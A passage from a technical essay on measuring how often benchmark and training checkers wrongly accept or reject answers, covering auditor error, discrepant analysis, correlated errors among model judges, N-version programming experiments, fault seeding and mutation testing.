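apparent *a* = *a* + [*qfJ* − *c*]/(1 − *q*′)

apparent *r* = *r* + [(1 − *q*)*gJ* − *c*]/*q*′

where *q*′ is the share of all answers that the auditor calls correct. The term *c* measures shared error. It is the share of answers that checker and auditor both accept, minus the share they would both accept if their errors were independent. In the example, *qfJ* is 0.0153, while *c* is 0 for independent errors and 0.0276 for the complete overlap just described. Independent mistakes by the auditor make the checker look worse, and shared ones make it look better, so a developer can't assume that a sloppy audit is at least a pessimistic one. Nor can the developer calculate *c* from the two sets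 of verdicts, since it depends on which answers are truly correct.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

Bringing in a third reviewer only where the checker and the auditor disagree misses the errors they share. Medical researchers call this approach discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, accept the result when the two agree, and use another test to resolve disagreements.

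*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* gives an example. The new test detects two kinds of bacteria. For one of them, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, it found 10 of the 11 samples that the reference called positive and cleared 45 of the 47 that the reference called negative. That is a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. After the researchers re-tested the disagreements by another method, both figures rose to 100%. (The published totals also change by more than three re-tested samples can explain.)

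Under this procedure, the new test's apparent accuracy cannot fall. Re-checking can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but no one re-checks the cases where the two tests agree and may both be wrong. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would produce much the same improvement. With independent 3% errors, the auditor and the checker in the running example disagree on 1,052 of the 10,000 answers. Tossing a coin for each of these would cut the apparent *a* from 8.8% to 4.2% and the apparent *r* from 11.7% to 6.0%, both below the true rates.

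A perfect third reviewer would do well in this case, giving 4.8% and 9.7%. Subtil and colleagues likewise find that discrepant analysis is the best of the methods they compare in some scenarios, even though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. But if the checker shares all of the auditor's mistakes, even a perfect third reviewer leaves the estimates at 2.0% and 7.1%, because those mistakes are all in cases where the auditor and checker agree.

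The solution is to also send the third reviewer a random sample of the agreements and scale up the number of errors they find. In the example with complete overlap, 120 of the 5,520 answers that both accept are wrong, so a random sample of 400 would contain about nine wrong answers.

Medical studies handle disputed samples differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* and *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* both describe extra tests on these samples but leave the results out of their accuracy figures. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* instead re-tests the disputed samples and takes the majority of three results, one of which comes from the test under evaluation.

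### Combining auditors by a fixed rule

A composite reference avoids giving the checker a vote. Several auditors judge every sampled answer, and a rule chosen in advance turns their judgments into one. The choice of rule matters, as the running example shows when each auditor makes independent errors of 3% in both directions:

| An answer counts as correct if | Apparent *a* | Apparent *r* |
|---|---|---|
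| One auditor says so | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Both of two auditors say so | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Either of two auditors says so | 5.1% | 13.2% |
| At least two of three auditors say so | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| (True values) | 5.0% | 10.0% |

If both auditors must approve an answer, almost no wrong answers count as correct. This corrects the estimate of *r*, but it doubles the false alarms that inflate the estimate of *a*. Accepting either auditor's approval has the opposite effect. A developer with two auditors can therefore accept either approval when estimating *a* and require both when estimating *r*.

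All of these gains depend on the auditors erring independently. Three auditors who misread the same instruction in the same way are no better than one. The checker must also stay out of the composite, which medical studies don't always manage with the tests they evaluate. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* lists a 2014 comparison of four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea that counted a patient as infected if at least two of those same four tests were positive. (Latent-class models take a different route and treat every source as fallible, the checker included.)

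### How human reviewers compare

In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had the engineers judge each task before they saw the automated analysis. This guards against one kind of shared error, though the engineers did see the reference solution. They found 249 of the 286 flagged tasks broken, while the agents and their researcher found 200, so the two reviews disagreed on at least 49 tasks (17%) and possibly as many as 123 (43%). The engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

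The agents and engineers disagreed most about tests that check too little. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. An estimate of how often SWE-Bench Pro accepts bad code would therefore be more than twice as high if it were based on the engineers' judgments rather than the agents'.

In a later overhaul of the same benchmark, auditors both raised false alarms and missed real faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to flag suspect tasks (also 200, by coincidence) and paid 23 engineers to rule on every flag. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often where an agent had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. A final pass over the whole benchmark added unstated requirements to the instructions of 94 more tasks, most of which the agents had not flagged. Some of those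 edits may have been precautionary, but they suggest that reviewing only the flagged tasks would have left many faults in place.

Dan and colleagues also tested repairs in a way that relied less on opinion. After one engineer repaired an instruction, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a program from the new text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. This shows that someone working only from the instruction can write a program that passes, but not that every correct program will pass.

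### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured its auditors' errors directly. In a study published in 2026, it asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and decide whether they would merge each one. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

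The maintainers accepted only 68% of the previously merged patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. This is the correction for auditor error with *f* set to 32% and *g* to zero. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, 32 of which were accepted. Its Wilson interval is 54% to 80%, so the model's 50% could be anything from 43% to 63%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

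After the adjustment, maintainers would have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The tests were not necessarily wrong to accept the other half, because maintainers could turn down a working patch for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Only rejections for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code count against the tests. Judging patches by whether they would be merged also hides cases where the tests rejected a working patch. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid one for one task (3.7%, with an exact interval of 0.1% to 19%). They would not have counted a patch that worked but was badly written.

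### Models as auditors

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's checker. It picked 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the checker accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's website gives these rates as 8% and 25%.

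Both figures must be shares of all reviewed attempts, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong, which is roughly the sum of 8.5% and 24%. If the two figures were *a* and *r*, the overall error rate would lie between them. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) treats the 24% as *r*, the share of correct patches that failed. The implied values of *a* and *r* are higher than the reported figures. If the checker passed half of the attempts, *a* would be about 25% and *r* about 37%. Whatever the pass rate, *a* would be at least 11% and *r* at least 26%.

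There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, Noqta reports 789 reviewed attempts, but they come from only 30 tasks. If errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the attempts are worth about 58 independent checks, which gives the 24% a margin of about 11 points either way. Second, Datacurve used the audit to promote a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, whose checker came out with error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. A lower error rate is still plausible, because Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written tests of observable behaviour.

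The judge disputed 1.4% of the tests' verdicts on DeepSWE. If it had made independent mistakes 3% of the time, it would have disputed about 3% of the verdicts of even a perfect checker. So either it was very accurate on those tasks or it made the same mistakes as the tests, which is a real possibility because Datacurve both wrote the tests and chose the judge. In either case, the result doesn't show how accurate the judge was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are often less clear.

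TinyV also relied on models for its finding that 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. Xu and colleagues used two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, to judge the 226,000 answers that the matcher had rejected, and counted an answer as correct only if both models labeled it correct. They then read 200 randomly chosen answers from the 87,000 that met this standard and found one mistake.

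That check shows that nearly all of the 87,000 were correct. Even if 2.8% of them were mistakes, the top of the exact interval, the share would fall only to about 37%. But no one sampled the other 139,000 answers, which at least one model had called wrong. If 5% of those were correct, the share would rise to 42%, so 38.5% is closer to a lower limit than to a central estimate. Both models also compared each answer with the stored reference, so they could repeat the matcher's mistake wherever the reference was wrong. The researchers mention three questions where the models noticed a bad reference.

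Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, required more evidence for each verdict. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. If a model flagged a test as possibly rejecting correct code, it had to write an alternative fix and run the test on it. If it flagged a passing patch as possibly wrong, it had to supply a script that exposed the fault. Running the code shows what the test does, but someone still has to judge whether the alternative fix is reasonable.

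Two of the researchers checked 105 of the results without knowing what the models had concluded and without AI help:

| What the models had concluded | Items | What the two people concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The test demands something the task leaves open | 45 | Both agreed on 33 |
| The test is fair | 30 | One disagreed on 3, the other on 1 |
| The passing patch is wrong | 15 | One agreed on 10, the other on 12 |
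| The passing patch is correct | 15 | Each disagreed on 1 |

The people agreed with the models when the models found no fault, but doubted roughly a quarter of the faults the models reported. The models therefore seem to report too many faults. The samples are small, however. People agreed with 33 of the 45 reported faults, which gives a Wilson interval of 59% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues also re-examined a random 79 of the tasks that had raised no suspicion, a step that discrepant analysis omits. They found one task with a confirmed fault and another with a fault that only one model upheld.

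The two models differed far more over patches than over tests. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 for which tasks had a suspect test and 0.50 for which patches were wrong. As a result, the share of the 1,854 passing patches that counts as wrong depends on the rule for combining the models' opinions:

| A passing patch counts as wrong if | Share |
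|---|---|
| Either model says so | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol says so | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 says so | 38% |
| Both models say so | 35% |
| Both say so and a script exposes the fault | 26% |

Zhang and colleagues report the last figure and call it conservative because it leaves out incomplete fixes and any fault that no script exposed.

### When the specification leaves the answer open

Even careful auditors will disagree on some cases. One SWE-Gym task, from the data-analysis library pandas, is to add a warning when a program uses an outdated feature. The task description does not give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the pandas developers wrote. All eight training attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, and four failed only this test. An auditor who goes by the task description would count four false rejections,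 while one who thinks the patch should match the project's real behaviour would count none.

A similar task in SWE-Bench Pro is to list the applications installed on a Mac. Under the task's instructions, a program that cannot read an application's name should use the name of the application's folder instead. For a folder called "Sample.app", two of the agent set-ups that Dan and colleagues tested reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test requires "Sample".

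In such cases the auditor's error rate is undefined, so the correction formula cannot be applied, and adding auditors only shows how many people prefer each reading. An audit can avoid false precision by counting undetermined cases separately. Zhang and colleagues do this for passing patches, counting 26% as wrong by their strict rule and another 37% as undetermined because the models did not both call them correct. The share that is wrong could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 63%, a far wider range than sampling error alone would give for 1,854 patches.

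The other option is to clarify the task's instructions so that they settle the question. Dan and colleagues added to the Mac instruction that the program should remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems they tested then solved a task that none had solved before. Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks in the same way and measured the effect on the model they were training. The model's average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on 154 repaired tasks and did not change on 92 tasks they left alone.

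## What does disagreement between two checkers prove?

Human review is expensive, but a second automatic checker can review every answer at little cost. When the two checkers give opposite verdicts on an answer, we can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing the correct verdict.

Suppose a second checker with *a* = 10% and *r* = 20% joins the running example. Suppose also that the two checkers' errors are conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knows whether an answer is correct, one checker's verdict gives no further information about the other's. The first checker rejects 10% of the 6,000 correct answers and the second rejects 20% of those, so they both reject 120. The same multiplication gives the other cells:

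| | Both accept | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 4,320 | 1,080 | 480 | 120 |
| Truly wrong | 20 | 180 | 380 | 3,420 |
| Total | 4,340 | 1,260 | 860 | 3,540 |

The developer sees only the bottom row. The checkers disagree on 1,260 + 860 = 2,120 answers, or 21.2%.

### From disagreements to error rates

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the checkers' overall error rates, counting mistakes in both directions. The first checker is wrong on 800 of the 10,000 answers (8%) and the second on 1,600 (16%). Since there are only two possible verdicts, the checkers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Adding *e*₁ and *e*₂ counts each of those answers once, but it also counts the answers that both get wrong, and counts them twice. If *b* is the share that both get wrong, the disagreement rate is therefore

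*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

In the example, *b* is (120 + 20)/10,000 = 1.4%, and 8% + 16% − 2.8% = 21.2%.

Because *b* cannot be negative, the two error rates add up to at least *d*, so at least one of them is *d*/2 or more. A disagreement rate of 21.2% therefore proves that at least one checker is wrong on at least 10.6% of the answers. This bound requires no labels and no assumption about how the checkers' errors are related. With 10,000 independent answers, *d* can be estimated to within 0.8 percentage points.

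The bound does not show which checker is worse. The first could be perfect and the second wrong on 21.2% of the answers, or the other way round. Knowing one error rate narrows the range for the other. Because *b* cannot exceed *e*₁, *e*₂ must lie between *d* − *e*₁ and *d* + *e*₁. If an audit shows that the first checker is wrong on 8% of answers, the second must be wrong on between 13.2% and 29.2%.

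Without such an audit, nothing sets an upper limit on the errors. Both checkers could be wrong about every answer they agree on, and the bottom row of the table would look the same. If they never disagree, their error rates are equal, but the shared rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) derives bounds without labels from the fact that any disagreement means the experts can't both be perfect, while complete agreement does not rule out any shared error rate. Some of these bounds need only each expert's totals. In the running example, the checkers accept 5,600 and 5,200 answers, so they must disagree on at least 400, and at least one of them must err on 2% or more. This bound is far weaker than the 10.6% obtained from answer-by-answer verdicts, which is a good reason to store those verdicts.

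An audit of the agreements can supply the missing term, *b*. Suppose an auditor who makes no mistakes reads 300 of the 7,880 answers on which the checkers agree and finds that both are wrong on 5 (1.7%, with an exact interval of 0.5% to 3.8%). Agreements make up 78.8% of all answers, so *b* is about 1.3%. The identity then gives 23.8% for the sum of the two error rates, with a range of 22% to 27%, compared with a true sum of 24%.

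If there are more than two checkers, assuming that their errors are independent can replace the audit. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* that, under this assumption, the error rates of several classifiers can be calculated from how often they agree.

### How much error agreement can hide

Two checkers cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. They must also overlap if their error rates add up to more than 100%. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds:

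max(0, *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*e*₁, *e*₂)

For the running pair, *b* can be anything from 0% to 8%, and the disagreement rate changes with it:

| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong | Disagreement | Error rate proved for at least one checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% | 12% |
| Conditionally independent | 1.4% | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| The second checker shares all of the first's errors | 8% | 8% | 4% |

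The checkers' accuracy is the same in all three rows. A developer who saw disagreement fall from 21.2% to 8% might think the checkers had improved, when they had only become more alike.

For benchmarks and training, the most damaging overlap is usually on wrong answers that both checkers accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and measure it as a share of all wrong answers. It splits into two parts:

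false agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + *ρ*√[*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)]

The first part is the overlap that independent errors would produce. In the second, *ρ* is the correlation between the two checkers' errors on wrong answers. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since the covariance of two yes-or-no events is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances.

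If the checkers' false acceptance rates are 5% and 10% and their errors are independent, both will accept about 0.5% of the wrong answers, or 20 of the 4,000. The square-root term is about 6.5%, so a correlation of 0.3 adds nearly two percentage points and raises the number of shared false acceptances to about 98. The maximum is 200, reached when the second checker accepts every wrong answer the first accepts. Disagreement would expose 90% of the first checker's false acceptances if errors were independent, about half at a correlation of 0.3, and none at the maximum.

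### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In a technique called N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. Both ideas depend on the versions rarely producing the same wrong output.

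Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

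Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

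Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

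The result provoked a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own later experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

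Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. Their critics had not tested for such shared failures, but a NASA-led team that included one of them, John Kelly, did so on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

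Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence, but their results also show that redundancy can help. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate for groups of three would have been around 0.000001.

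### AI programs and judges

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running a range of models, produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

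A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the three-program groups still failed on some inputs, and the worst groups failed on 419.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about model judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as the truth.

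The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes using the design effect, the same formula that applies to several answers to one task. For nine judges the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so the panel is worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for a panel of independent judges.

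All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The task has three labels, so judges can all be wrong and still disagree. This happened on 22 of the 51 items, so a developer would at least have seen a disagreement there. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong label. These were 9.1% of the 319 items on which the judges were unanimous. If checkers can only accept or reject, those that are wrong about the same answer always give the same verdict, so a developer would see no disagreement when all of them are wrong.

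Ambiguity does not seem to be the main cause of the shared "errors", although many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous and some of the errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed, it was worth 1.99. Stronger judges may not be more independent, since Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

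Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied false agreement, where checkers accept the same false claim. They took true factual claims, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three smaller models whether the altered claims were true. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would if their errors were independent when a number had changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name had. The average error correlations were similar in the two cases (0.40 and 0.37). The multiples probably differ because the models missed fewer of the changed names, which makes the rate of shared errors expected under independence very small.

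Like discrepant analysis, a system that sends an answer to a person only when the judges disagree would miss all of these unanimous mistakes. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text, the models never unanimously accepted a false claim. A real system would have to find its own references, which may be incomplete or wrong.

### Mixing model families

A common remedy is to choose judges from different developers, on the theory that models with different training will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on five sets of true and false claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read the models' text outputs and also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Their two kinds of probe, mass-mean and logistic,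 differ in how they find the direction in the activations that separates true claims from false ones.

| | Pairs from the same family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both kinds of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and rose slightly with logistic probes. This is partly because two of the families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, false agreement with logistic probes is 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs, and the mass-mean figures don't change.

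Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, because these checkers were wrong often enough to make many of the same errors by chance. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair's errors is much more useful than knowing which companies built the models. Lower correlation should matter more, in relative terms, for accurate checkers. If both had a false acceptance rate of 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement by about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%.

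The same formula explains another of their results, that replacing text outputs with mass-mean probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The independent part fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation part fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent.

Kohli's panel shows a similarly weak effect of model family. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for mixed-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all mixed-family, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

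Using different models seems better than asking one model repeatedly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes of three and five programs. The votes achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure dropped below 30% when all the programs in a vote came from the same model.

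### Asking about the opposite

Two checkers that agree with each other can still be shown to be wrong if both accept contradictory claims. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. A checker that accepts both has accepted a false claim, and we can tell this without doing any arithmetic. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

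The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so the floor has the same denominator as the false agreement rate and cannot exceed it.

Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the actual false agreement rate is 10%. On the other 4, both reject the true claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. On another 80 pairs, both checkers correctly accept only the true claim, and without labels the 4 shared flips look the same as these 80.

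This is also the idea behind their proof that the floor is the best possible lower bound. For each pair, there are three cases:

- Both checkers accept both claims, so there is a false agreement whichever claim is true.
- Both checkers accept exactly one claim in common, so there is a false agreement only if that claim is false.
- They accept no claim in common, so there is no false agreement.

The verdicts are compatible with any choice of which claim is true in each pair. The false agreement rate for the 100 pairs could therefore be anywhere from the floor of 6%, if every claim in the middle group is true, to 90%, if every one is false. Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot narrow that range without an assumption about which claims are true.

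The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the checker. With text outputs, it was between 71% and 98% on the four datasets that had suitable pairs. Those figures overstate how well the method works, because the models said "yes" too readily and so often contradicted themselves. When the researchers raised the threshold for acceptance to match the probes' acceptance rates, the range fell to between 30% and 78%. On three of the datasets, a typical pair of models was then wrong on 8% to 37% of the claims they jointly accepted, but the floor could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

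The floor misses almost all false agreement between consistent checkers. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which taught them to give opposite verdicts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the floor accounted for just 5% of the mass-mean probes' false agreement, and shared flips made up 73%. A floor near zero may therefore mean either that two checkers share few errors or that they are consistently wrong together.

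The method also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. If a badly written pair contains two true claims, accepting both is correct, but the floor wrongly includes it as an error.

Competing answers to a mathematics problem can reveal errors, as opposite claims can. If a problem has one numerical solution and two model judges each accept both 12 and 15, they share at least one false acceptance, even if neither number is right. Counting such cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but not a rate, because nobody knows how many of the answers are wrong. This method never reveals an error in an exact answer matcher, because a matcher with a wrong stored answer accepts only that answer.

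## What do test cases with a known answer reveal about a checker?

A developer who constructs the test answers knows the right verdict on each one and can tell which of the checker's verdicts are wrong, whereas opposite claims can show only that one of two verdicts is wrong. For example, adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, while adding 1 to a correct number makes it wrong. The developer submits many answers of both kinds and counts how many correct ones the checker rejects (false rejections) and how many wrong ones it accepts (false acceptances).

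Nobody has to read these answers, so a large sample takes little work. A short program needs only seconds to write the 1,825 wrong answers required for a one-point margin on *a*, whereas an auditor would have to read thousands of randomly drawn answers to find that many wrong ones. But the resulting rate measures how the checker handles that program's answers, and a real model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

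### Planting faults in a program

Software engineers have used this method since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known faults in a program before testing it. The share of planted faults that the tests find then indicates how many natural faults they have missed. A survey of testing methods by the US standards agency, NIST, gives Mills's estimate of the number of natural faults as

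*E* = *IS*/*K*

where *S* is the number of planted faults, *K* is how many of those the tests find, and *I* is how many natural faults they find. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults, and testing finds 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If testing also finds 80% of the natural faults, those 40 are 80% of the total, so the program had about 50 and 10 remain.

Mills also derived a confidence level for the case where testing finds all *S* planted faults and at most *E* natural ones. The confidence that the program had at most *E* natural faults is *S*/(*S* + *E* + 1). To see why, suppose it had *E* + 1. If all faults are equally easy to find, they turn up in random order, and testing can find every planted fault while missing a natural one only if the last fault in that order is natural. The chance of this is (*E* + 1)/(*S* + *E* + 1), and the confidence is one minus that chance. If testing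 finds all 99 planted faults and no natural ones, we can be 99% confident that there were no natural faults. If it finds all 9 planted faults and at most 10 natural ones, the confidence that there were at most 10 natural faults is 45%.

Both formulas assume that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. If testing finds 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the natural ones, and that 40% amounts to 40 faults, then there were 100 natural faults and 60 remain, rather than the estimated 10.

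There is good reason to doubt that planted errors are as hard to find as accidental ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) explain that people who plant faults tend to choose simple ones. In practice, seeding has estimated the number of easy-to-find faults well and the number of hard-to-find ones badly. Aurigemma and Panko also tested two automatic spreadsheet checkers on 97 errors that students had made by accident, and both were almost useless at flagging them. In an earlier study with 17 planted errors, the two best tools had caught 84% and 80%. The two studies used different tools, which may explain part of the gap. However, human inspectors did about as well on the accidental errors as others had done on planted ones, so planted errors may make one checker look better than it is and not another.

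### Mutation testing

In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward used the same idea to judge the tests rather than the program. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests reject, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. One minus the mutation score is the test suite's false acceptance rate on mutants.

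The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is that competent programmers write almost correct programs, so their mistakes resemble small changes to a correct program. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. NIST stresses that neither hypothesis can be proved and that both need evidence from a wide variety of programs.

A changed program can still be correct. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) used a language model to write mutants of short programming exercises, and 65 of them survived even an extended set of tests. Nine of the 65 (14%) were equivalent to the correct program, so the tests were right to accept them. Another 49 had serious bugs in unusual cases. For example, one exercise asks how often one string occurs inside another, and its tests never try an empty string. Some mutants misbehaved only where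 the exercise was unclear. One exercise says to merge three dictionaries but does not say which value to keep when they share a key. A false acceptance rate based on all 65 mutants would therefore be too high.

### Rewriting correct answers

Mathematical answers are easier to alter safely, because simple rules guarantee that a rewrite has the same value. Xin used this to audit four configurations of common answer matchers. The audit started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from existing datasets and 2,000 made up to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals. A program applied 43 transformations to them, some preserving the meaning and some changing it, and the matchers returned 307,420 verdicts.

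A matcher may reject a form that its designers never meant it to handle. Xin therefore scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite that it claims to support, and on that basis acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The paper describes this as a comparison on identical inputs, but the number of rewrites varied from 22,953 to 31,266. The published counts for unsupported forms make it possible to put all four on the same 31,266 rewrites:

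| Configuration | Accepted, supported forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Three-stage matcher (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | about 42% |

The top two checkers perform almost equally well when both have to handle every case. The last two are the same software library with different settings, and they gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Benchmark reports rarely list the settings used.

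A result like this is stronger than a disagreement between checkers because every rewrite is correct, so each rejection is a matcher error and no auditor has to judge it. Xin did have to decide which forms each matcher claims to support, and published those decisions so that others could dispute them.

### Wrong patches as a guide to better tests

For larger programs, it is much harder to produce wrong answers that look plausible. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write them, used them to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and then re-examined real patches that had passed. Their procedure has four steps:

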